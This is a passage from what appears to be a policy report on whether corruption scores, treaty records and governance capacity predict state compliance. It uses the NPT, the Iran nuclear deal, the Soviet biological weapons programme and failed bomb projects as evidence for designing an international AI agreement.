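Statistical studies of whether the treaty limits proliferation have produced conflicting results. Jo and Gartzke (2007) found that states that had signed the treaty were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that it had not deterred the spread of nuclear weapons worldwide. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), whose work CSIS summarises, reviewed 13 quantitative studies, of which six found less proliferation among NPT members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Recoding a handful of cases can change a result, because there are few weapons programmes to study and it is often unclear when the secret ones began and ended.

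Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to separate the treaty's effect on its members from the tendency of states with little interest in nuclear weapons to join. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT, taking account of its earlier willingness to join treaties, and paired members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. They estimated that non-members pursued nuclear weapons at a rate of 6.65 per cent a year and members at 1.14 per cent, a reduction of more than four-fifths.

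If the matching worked, the treaty restrains states a great deal. But a government's secret wish for a bomb could affect both its decision to join and its later conduct, and no measure of its other treaties will fully capture that wish. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden influence like this would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Some restraint is therefore likely, though the true effect could be much smaller than they estimated.

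About 97 per cent of the treaty's parties have no finding against them, but whether that figure helps predict compliance with an AI agreement depends on which explanation is right. If inspections restrained the members, negotiators could expect similar compliance with an AI agreement only if its inspections worked about as well. If the treaty mostly attracted states that didn't want nuclear weapons anyway, its record is a poor guide to an agreement with states that very much want advanced AI.

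### Counting 22 agreements instead of one

NPT membership distinguishes between states so poorly that Kaplow built a finer measure from 22 agreements on nuclear weapons, safeguards and security. The simplest version is the share of available agreements that a state has joined. But this share is zero for both Costa Rica in 1960, which could have joined only one agreement, and India in 2000, which had turned down seven. It also counts an obscure protocol as much as a major treaty.

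Kaplow's alternative is an item response model, a method that political scientists also use to work out legislators' views from their votes. Models of this kind typically have the form

probability that state *i* joins agreement *j* = *F*(*β*<sub>j</sub>*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *α*<sub>j</sub>)

where *θ* is the state's support for non-proliferation, *α* reflects how hard the agreement is to accept, and *β* is how strongly joining depends on support. *F* turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Take two states with support of 1 and 2, and let *F* be the common logistic function. If *β* is 4 and *α* is 6, their chances of joining are 12 and 88 per cent, so joining reveals a lot. If *β* is 0.4 and *α* is 0.6, the chances are 45 and 55 per cent, and it reveals almost nothing. The model estimates all these quantities together from who joined what. The NPT came out near the middle of the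 22 for how much it reveals.

States with weapons programmes had lower scores on average than other states, so the measure contains some information about intentions. But its rankings are strange. The United States fell from 27th in 1990 to 111th in 2010 because other states kept joining agreements while its score had hardly changed since the early 1980s. India had one of the five lowest scores in 1990 but had overtaken 36 states by 2010, although it had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and still refused to join the NPT.

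The score measures willingness to join agreements, which Kaplow takes as a sign of policy preferences. It was not meant to measure compliance. The American ranking may partly reflect how hard it is to get a treaty through the Senate. The ranking could be a useful warning that the United States might not ratify an AI agreement, but it would not help much in judging whether the country would comply after ratifying.

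### Threats and types of government

Jo and Gartzke found that security concerns and technological capability were important in explaining which states started weapons programmes. Security concerns, economic capability and domestic politics helped explain which states acquired weapons. Other studies that CSIS cites link proliferation to long rivalries and military disputes.

Security threats have an advantage over governance scores as predictors because they can change as quickly as the situation does. They also fit cases that corruption doesn't, such as South Korea, which faced a hostile neighbour when it started a weapons programme in the 1970s and gave the programme up under pressure from the United States, its protector. But threats also produce many false alarms, since plenty of states with dangerous neighbours have never tried to build a bomb. Governments act on the danger they perceive,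 which outsiders can easily misjudge. Sagan's *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011) credits case studies and statistical work with improving our understanding of states' varied motives, but still finds serious gaps.

All six violators were authoritarian when they broke the rules, but most dictatorships, like most states with low CPI scores, have never been caught cheating on the NPT. Flagging authoritarian states would therefore also produce many false alarms. It would still probably be more selective than a CPI cut-off of 50, because many countries below 50 are democracies.

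However, democracies have built nuclear weapons too. India and Israel did, but they never joined the NPT and so had no such promise to break. In their work on torture, Powell and Staton similarly argued that a government likely to be held to a treaty will avoid ratifying one it intends to violate. The type of government may predict who would cheat on an agreement better than it predicts who would want what the agreement forbids, though there are too few cases to be sure. South Korea is an exception, since its laser enrichment took place under elected governments.

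### What the nuclear-armed parties owe

The treaty record is least informative about the states that an AI agreement would need most, the United States and China, whose companies build the leading AI models. Both are among the five parties that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. They never made the other parties' promise to forgo those weapons, so their clean records on that promise are not evidence of restraint.

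The nuclear-weapon states' main duty concerning their own arsenals is to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. The treaty sets no limit on warheads and no deadline for eliminating them. Scheinman (2021) describes how parties have split into rigid camps over this duty. Some see the patchy progress as a sign of bad faith, while others blame relations between the major powers. The wording does little to settle the dispute, because a state can negotiate for decades without agreeing on anything and still claim that it negotiated in good faith.

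Recent conduct would matter to a forecaster but is hard to record as a breach. President Trump declined a Russian proposal to spend another year observing the limits of New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Trump said that a future arrangement should include China, which is greatly expanding its arsenal. American officials accuse China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, contrary to the 1996 test ban treaty, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing. None of this has led to a finding against any state under the NPT, and nobody has the authority to make one.

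The lack of progress could also affect how the non-nuclear parties behave. If they decide that the nuclear-armed parties are not keeping their side of the bargain, their own past compliance may become a worse guide to their future behavior, as Kaplow's earlier study of track records would suggest. Scheinman notes that some experts expect new arms control treaties to influence whether other states seek nuclear weapons or accept tighter rules, while others are less sure.

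### The 2026 Review Conference

About every five years, the parties hold a conference to review how the NPT is working. The 11th ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Diplomats from 130 states had spent four weeks on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

The worst dispute was over a sentence in the draft that said Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

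In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds that the parties remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy.

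A failed review conference changes no state's obligations, so it should not count as a breach in any state's treaty record. It does show a weakness in how the parties review one another. The conferences are the treaty's main occasion for examining what its five nuclear-armed parties have done about disarmament, but final documents are adopted by consensus, so any of the five can block a conclusion about its own conduct.

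## The Iran nuclear deal

At the 2026 review conference, Iran rejected a sentence saying that it could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. It had accepted nearly the same words in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the nuclear deal it made with Britain, France, Germany, the United States, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal is a good test of both corruption indices and treaty records as predictors, because its main limits were numbers that inspectors could measure and the seven countries had very different corruption scores.

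### What each side promised

Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, which is enough for a power station, and keep less than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years it would install no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its Natanz plant. It also agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and to rebuild its Arak reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium.

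In return, Iran would regain much of its foreign trade. The Security Council would end the sanctions in its earlier resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, the European Union would again allow banking, insurance and oil trade with Iran, and the United States would stop applying many of its sanctions. The main relief would start only when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made its cuts, which it did in January 2016.

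The IAEA would keep inspectors in Iran for the long term, with electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Iran also agreed to apply the additional protocol. The most unusual checks were on supplies, with inspectors monitoring uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20. A secret enrichment plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, so a government would have to divert them from the monitored supply or build a second supply chain.

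### Why the deal was not a treaty

An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In 2015 Republicans held a majority there, and nearly all of them opposed the deal. The FDD (2018), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, recalled in testimony to Congress that a House committee had asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the deal was not a treaty. Kerry replied that getting a treaty through the Senate had become practically impossible.

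Weybrecht (2015) explains in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* that President Obama could make the deal without the Senate's approval because existing law already let a president waive the sanctions. Congress had given itself time to review the deal, but the deal's opponents lacked the supermajority needed to stop it. The waiver power also made the deal easy to leave, since a later president could stop waiving the sanctions. Weybrecht concluded in November 2015 that a president who did so would have a solid legal basis. By then, several Republican presidential candidates had vowed to repudiate the deal.

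In a letter to Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, the State Department described the deal as a set of "political commitments" that nobody had signed. It argued that the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran's knowledge that the United States could reimpose sanctions. This was a sensible response to the risk that Iran would cheat, but it offered no protection if the United States left the deal, as it later did while Pompeo was secretary of state.

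### From compliance to war

The IAEA's quarterly reports up to May 2018 showed Iran within the deal's main limits. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Each time it was over by less than a tonne and shipped the excess abroad. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, and by November it had reimposed all the sanctions it had lifted under the deal.

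Iran kept to the limits for about another year. European governments tried to keep trade going, but few companies would risk their American business for it. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would cut back its commitments in stages, arguing that the deal allowed this once sanctions returned. That July it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level. It resumed enrichment at Fordow in November and dropped the cap on centrifuges in January 2020. In 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol and began enriching to 60 per cent.

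According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. The deal's 300-kilogram limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin, and that much of it contains only about 203 kilograms of uranium. The amounts of uranium-235 are therefore roughly

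allowed by the deal: 203 kg × 3.67 per cent ≈ 7.4 kg

in the 60 per cent stock: 440.9 kg × 60 per cent ≈ 265 kg

or about 35 times as much. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has warned that it could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant for a second time. The finding concerned undeclared material left largely from work that predated the deal, not the deal's own limits. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack and bombed three nuclear sites.

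UN sanctions returned that autumn through an unusual rule in the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the deal. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The United States had tried to use the rule in August 2020, but the other permanent members rejected the attempt (Ghodoosi 2020). Britain, France and Germany told the Council that the United States was no longer a participant. Those three countries invoked the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, although Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. By leaving the deal, the United States had lost its strongest means of enforcing it and had to rely on allies that had stayed.

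The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

### Inspections and NPT membership in late 2026

As of December 2026, Iran is still a party to the NPT, but it is keeping inspectors out of the sites that worry them most. The IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. War then broke out, and in June 2026 the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead.

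Five months later Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. Nobody outside Iran can say where the highly enriched uranium is. The IAEA is also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the first strikes began, but they have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is.

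In October Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", as reported in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran says it will resume full safeguards when "legal and actual conditions permit", but considers this impossible while President Trump threatens further attacks. In PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran confuses cause and effect. Grossi has the stronger legal case, since Iran is still a party. But Iran's worry that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets is understandable. The country was bombed twice within nine months, and the United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Governments that regard their AI data centres as military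 assets may have the same worry about inspectors.

In September a member of Iran's parliament proposed an urgent motion to leave the NPT, saying membership only harmed the country, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). The article also quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, of parliament's national security committee, who said higher officials had given instructions not to withdraw. In late November the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting the leadership's decision, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

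Ardestani added that Iran should leave the treaty only once it has a nuclear weapon, because announcing an exit earlier would harm Iran and gain it nothing. This is one legislator's opinion, not policy, but the logic is sound. A government planning to build a bomb has good reason to stay in the treaty until the bomb is finished, so a state's continued membership is little evidence of its intentions.

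### What the scores and the records missed

The scores in this table come from Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2018* (2019).

| Country | CPI score, 2018 | Conduct under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 80 | Stayed in, and helped to restore UN sanctions in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 80 | Stayed in, and helped to restore UN sanctions in 2025 |
| France | 72 | Stayed in, and helped to restore UN sanctions in 2025 |
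| United States | 71 | Left in May 2018 |
| China | 39 | Stayed in |
| Iran | 28 | Kept to the main limits until mid-2019, then openly exceeded them |
| Russia | 28 | Stayed in |

The United States was the first party to leave the deal, but a planner who distrusted every country scoring below 50 on Transparency International's corruption index would have watched Iran, Russia and China instead. The US score did drop four points in the next index, and Transparency International warned of threats to the country's checks and balances, but the United States still ranked 22nd of 180, and that index came out eight months after the withdrawal. The deal required little of Russia and China, so their conduct under it is weak evidence of whether the index predicts compliance. The European parties' record is also imperfect, because in October 2023 they kept some sanctions that were due to lapse, citing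 Iran's own violations.

No corruption score could have predicted the American exit, because it involved no corruption. An elected president used his legal authority, and competent officials restored the sanctions within six months. If anything, good institutions made the exit more effective, since banks and shipping companies worldwide knew that the US Treasury would enforce them.

Iran scored low on the index and did eventually break the limits, as the index would predict, but sanctions relief fits the timing far better. Iran's score moved only a few points between 2016 and 2021, while its conduct went from compliance to enriching uranium to 60 per cent. It stayed within the limits while it had sanctions relief and for about a year afterwards. Inspectors still had wide access when Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, so inspection alone had not been holding it to them, though it did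 let everyone see each step within days or weeks.

Iran's treaty record was more useful than its corruption score. The IAEA's Board of Governors had found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 over work it had concealed, and the IAEA believes that Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003. Negotiators could reasonably expect more concealment, which was a good reason to monitor uranium ore and centrifuge rotors as well as known plants. Even while Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, it had not declared all the material from its earlier work, and this led to the Board's 2025 finding of non-compliance. The record correctly predicted that Iran would hide things, but it would have been a poor guide to whether Iran would respect a measured limit in exchange for sanctions relief.

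The United States had not been found in violation of the NPT, but a record of its exits from other agreements would have given some warning that it might leave the Iran deal. It had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2017 Trump had announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement.

### The American argument over leaving

Supporters of the withdrawal have a strong case that it was lawful. National Review's *A Trip Down Memory Lane* contends that the State Department's letter undercuts any claim of a binding American commitment. According to the FDD testimony, the Security Council resolution also did not legally require the United States to lift its sanctions. In October 2018, however, the International Court of Justice relied on a 1955 friendship treaty to order exemptions from the sanctions for humanitarian goods and aircraft safety. The United States responded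 by ending the treaty.

Critics of the deal also say that the United States was justified in leaving, because Iran received sanctions relief for only delaying its nuclear program. The cap on centrifuges would begin to lift after ten years, and the limit on enrichment would end after 15. The deal also did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supports. Shortly before the withdrawal, Israel revealed that its agents had taken an archive of weapons research from Tehran, which suggested that Iran had preserved the knowledge for later.

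Critics reply that Iran was within the deal's limits when the United States left, and that other governments will now expect American promises to last only as long as the president who makes them. Some evidence supports this. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and the Americans answered that they could not bind a successor. Those talks also had other problems, and Iran had not given up on American promises altogether, since it signed the memorandum of June 2026, though by then it was trying to end a war.

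The two sides are partly answering different questions. A government deciding whether to dismantle centrifuges, or to shut down a cluster of AI chips, will care more about how likely its partner is to leave than about whether it may lawfully do so. Weybrecht thought that repudiation would be lawful but treated whether it would be wise as a separate question. The critics have the stronger argument on that second question so far, because the deal would not have allowed Iran to enrich beyond 3.67 per cent until about 2030. Supporters blame the growth of Iran's stockpile on weak enforcement of the sanctions under Biden, and most of the 60 per cent material does date from those years.

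### Elections and exits

Trump campaigned against the deal in 2016, so his speeches were a better warning of the American exit than any governance score. In a democracy, opposition parties have a reason to attack what the government has negotiated, and if they win, they inherit all its legal powers. The Iran deal was especially vulnerable to a change of government because it depended on one party's support and one president's discretion.

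The risk grows with the length of the agreement. Suppose that each presidential election carries a one-in-four chance of bringing in a government that leaves. Iran's 15-year limits would have spanned four elections, so the chance of the United States staying to the end would be

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. The one-in-four figure is only an illustration, but even a party that seems fairly reliable at each election may not last 15 years.

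The same thing has happened with other agreements. The United States joined the Paris agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Canada, which scored 81 on the 2018 index, ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases under a Liberal government in 2002 and announced its withdrawal under a Conservative one in 2011. Ratification makes leaving more conspicuous but does not prevent it. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but President George W. Bush needed only to give six months' notice to withdraw.

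Well-governed states also leave treaties when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia. Their 2018 scores on the Corruption Perceptions Index ranged from 58 for Latvia to 85 for Finland.

An autocracy can abandon an agreement without changing its leader, so having fewer scheduled changes of leader does not make it a steadier partner. Khamenei had the final say over Iran's nuclear policy from before the deal until his death, and under him Iran both accepted the limits and abandoned them. Planners at least know when a democracy's government may change.

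## The Soviet biological weapons programme and failed bomb projects

The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while remaining a party to it, whereas the United States left the Iran deal openly. The Soviet Union was also one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive ratifications. Hiding a biological weapons programme as large as the Soviet one takes competent organisation, which many governments lack. Several dictators who wanted nuclear weapons never got them, and one explanation is that their states were too disorganised to build them.

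### A breach from the first day

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972. A few months earlier, Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a paper submitted to the US Congress. The country was therefore in breach from the day the treaty took effect in March 1975.

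The programme's 40 to 50 research, development and production sites belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. A small circle of senior scientists, General Staff officers and arms-industry officials kept the programme going. Civilian institutes made good cover because peaceful disease research needs many of the same people and buildings as weapons work.

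Western governments learned how big the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. The programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then the Soviet Union, a founding party to the convention, had been breaching it for 14 years with no formal finding against it on its record.

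Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Leitenberg adds that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev.

In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. But the officials who had run it kept their posts, and in September, after more defections, Britain and the United States said that it was continuing. Russia then agreed to give outsiders access to its military laboratories, but talks on how to do this ended in 1996 without result. Western aid for civilian research gave outsiders access to the Biopreparat and agriculture sites. Three military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. The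 Russian government denies having biological weapons, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

Soviet leaders may have thought that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but until mid-1971 US agencies used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports that it was secretly continuing. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book that Leitenberg co-wrote, suggests that this may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg himself concluded, after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

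### A treaty without inspectors

Britain's original draft of the convention provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed this when they negotiated the final text. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements to inform AI governance, notes that the convention has no formal inspection process. The convention relies on states to share information voluntarily. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

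Inspectors might have missed the programme anyway, as the IAEA missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons work while inspecting the country in the 1980s. But a right to visit Biopreparat's institutes would have made concealment harder, and refusing a visit would itself have been a warning.

Talks on adding inspections to the convention broke down in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary information. AI companies would probably raise the same objection. CBW Events reports that in 2022 the parties put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

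### Why some bomb projects stall

Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that later bomb projects went more slowly than earlier ones, even though nuclear technology had spread since the 1940s. Hymans counts 17 states that launched a dedicated project. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea had succeeded by 2012. Those three projects took 5, 18 and 29 years, an average of about 17.

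Hymans blames bad management. Most of the early projects were in states with professional civil services, while many later ones were in states whose rulers run agencies by handing out posts in return for loyalty. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012), an article based on the book, argues roughly that building a bomb requires large numbers of specialists to cooperate and think for themselves, and that a ruler who is used to giving orders prevents this by meddling in technical decisions and motivating people with money and fear. The specialists learn to avoid attention and blame one another, and they achieve less the harder the ruler pushes.

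Hymans also compared an index of government capacity with how efficiently the bomb projects ran. The book gives the correlation as 0.77, but Hymans later corrected it to −0.57, which means the index accounts for about 32% of the variation. Hymans calls the index "very crude" and relies mainly on case studies.

### Iraq and Libya

In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Saddam Hussein responded by releasing Iraq's top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest to lead a weapons project. According to Hymans, the project went fairly well until Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control. Kamel had rival teams duplicate one another's work and kept demanding changes of direction. When he asked how long the first working centrifuge would take, the scientist in charge thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel allowed 45 days, and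 the rushed machine broke on its first test. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

In his review of the book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Gaurav Kampani makes the good objection that Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Kampani points to Jafar's own authoritarian style, a shortage of skilled staff and weak industry. Iraq also built missiles and chemical and biological weapons under the same ruler, so patronage can't have ruined every complicated project.

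Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, draws on archives and fieldwork and disagrees with Hymans about who damaged the Iraqi programme. Scientists ran it with little interference for most of its life, and Saddam had no clear idea of how they were doing. In 1985 they promised a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Kamel, and Saddam put Kamel in charge of the programme. It then began to make progress, partly because Kamel bought equipment abroad. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, whereas Hymans thinks the project had already collapsed from within.

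Libya is a much clearer case of a state that couldn't do what its leader wanted. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s. Libya had so few scientists that it couldn't dismiss those who failed to come to work, and the Egyptians it hired went on strike in 1977. Phones and photocopiers did not work, and sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor. Libya had oil money and bought everything the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan offered for sale. But when inspectors arrived after Gaddafi gave up the bomb project in 2003, they found much of the equipment still in packing crates.

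### Pressure, bombing and weak commitment

Other explanations for the failures focus on what outsiders did. Bell et al. (2023) credit American policies and American-led agreements with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, and Dalton (2026) gives much of the credit to international institutions, security alliances and domestic laws. These explanations clearly fit some of the cases Hymans counts as failures. South Korea gave up its programme under American pressure, and Israel bombed a probable reactor in Syria.

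Limits on the supply of equipment and military attacks may also have slowed projects down. Hymans argues that export controls and inspections became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began, and that the 1981 bombing spurred Iraq on. Iran's case doesn't settle the argument, because nobody can separate the effects of bad management from those of the sabotage, sanctions, negotiated cap on enrichment and two rounds of bombing the country has faced since 2010.

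Both projects may have failed because the leaders did not want the bomb enough. VCDNP (2017), a Vienna research centre's summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, gives this as the main reason, alongside weak institutions. Hymans thinks the reverse is often true, and leaders lose interest because their programmes are going badly.

Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable, accepts that management matters but says the case studies can't show how much it matters compared with these other causes. Hymans agrees in his reply that researchers should now try to measure this. Bad management was very probably one cause of the slowdown, and in Libya it may have been enough to cause it by itself.

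### Well-run agencies in badly run states

Fuhrmann also points to Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China as exceptions. Both had rulers who put themselves above institutions, yet the Soviet Union built its bomb in four years, faster than any country except the United States. Hymans answers that even Stalin left physicists considerable autonomy, and that a skilful Chinese general, Nie Rongzhen, protected scientists there from political interference.

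This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it weakens the case for using a national governance score. A government can protect one agency from the corruption and disorder around it, and is most likely to do so for a project it cares about. Bribery was common in the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev, so a corruption index would probably have rated the country badly, yet his government expanded the biological weapons programme.

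North Korea, a more recent example, had already tested nuclear weapons when it first appeared in the Corruption Perceptions Index in 2011, with a score of 1.0 out of 10. It is the only one of the six states that the IAEA's Board has found in non-compliance to have built such weapons. A low score on the index therefore does not prove that a state is too disorganised to cheat.

### Willingness and capacity

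How a state behaves under an agreement depends on whether its leaders want to comply and whether the state can carry out their decisions. The table gives a likely outcome and an example for each combination.

| | Strong capacity | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders want to comply** | The state keeps its promise and can prove it (South Africa after it dismantled its nuclear weapons) | The state falls short, or complies and can't prove it (Iraq after 1995, on one reading) |
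| **Leaders want to violate** | The state can cheat and hide it for years (the Soviet Union) | The state tries to cheat and gets nowhere (Libya) |

Iraq's place in the table is debatable. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, it destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 but kept no records that could prove this to inspectors. In August 1995 Saddam ordered officials to cooperate fully, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. Braut-Hegghammer (2023) argues in *Cheaters Dilemma* that the regime had far more trouble making its subordinates cooperate than outsiders realised. The regime also feared that admitting earlier lies would strengthen the case for war.

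The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on willingness. It argues that Iraq's leaders doubted the United States would ever let sanctions end, so they had little to gain from being open. Both explanations could be partly true. Either way, the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed.

Even a perfect measure of governance capacity would only show a planner whether a state's capacity is weak or strong. Weak capacity may leave the state unable to keep its promise or unable to carry out a violation, and the planner can't tell which from the score.

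Willingness and capacity are related, however. Way and Weeks (2012) found that a country's type of regime was strongly related to whether it pursued nuclear weapons. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer cites research showing that dictators who concentrate power in their own hands are more likely to seek a nuclear weapon but less likely to get one. The methods that keep them in power also weaken the institutions they would need to build one.

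### Bans and regulators

As Simmons noted, capacity matters less when a treaty only requires governments to refrain from something. A badly governed state may therefore comply with a ban even if its leaders want to break it, but it will struggle to run a competent regulator. The AI proposals that Wasil and colleagues review include international bodies that would police a ban by detecting unauthorised AI development, and bodies that would certify national regulators.

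Suppose that state A has a 10 per cent chance of having leaders who want to cheat, and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at whatever its leaders attempt. For state B the figures are 30 and 10 per cent. If willingness and capacity are independent, the chances are

successful violation of a ban: A, 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 per cent; B, 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 per cent

working regulator: A, 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 per cent; B, 0.70 × 0.10 = 7 per cent

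State A is more likely to break the ban successfully, even though its leaders are much less likely to want to. It is also about ten times as likely to run a working regulator. The numbers are invented, and a real state may be good at secret research and bad at licensing. But the example shows why a single ranking of states by governance can't be used for both kinds of agreement. Under a ban, inspectors should spend much of their time in capable states, including those with excellent scores. Under an agreement that requires states to regulate, those with low scores will need training and money.

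Libya's failure may make weak states look safer than they would be under an AI agreement. Libya could buy nuclear equipment but couldn't make it work. A government that wants a forbidden AI system might avoid this problem by paying a foreign company to build and run the data centre. A weak state may also be unable to stop a company from doing forbidden work on its territory, even if its own officials couldn't do that work.

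A capable state that meant to cheat could use its own regulator as cover, much as the Soviet Union used Biopreparat. An agreement that relied on national regulators would therefore also need outsiders who could check what those regulators had approved.

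## Pandemic preparedness scores and Covid-19

National governance scores are a crude guide to whether a state can run an inspectorate or a licensing office. An obvious improvement is to score countries on the particular field an agreement covers. The Global Health Security Index does this for epidemics, ranking countries by how ready they are for an outbreak. A group of experts published it in October 2019, about two months before Covid-19 appeared.

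### What states owe one another in an outbreak

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations' health agency. Its *International health regulations* describes the rules of that name, last rewritten in 2005, as the legal framework for health emergencies that could cross borders. The rules bound 196 states when the pandemic began. Each state must be able to detect and respond to outbreaks, and must tell WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. It must also report regularly on its capacities, and explain itself if it restricts trade or travel much more than WHO advises.

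WHO's regulations bind all members except those that opt out by a deadline, so the selection effect is weaker than for most treaties. But WHO cannot inspect a country uninvited or punish it.

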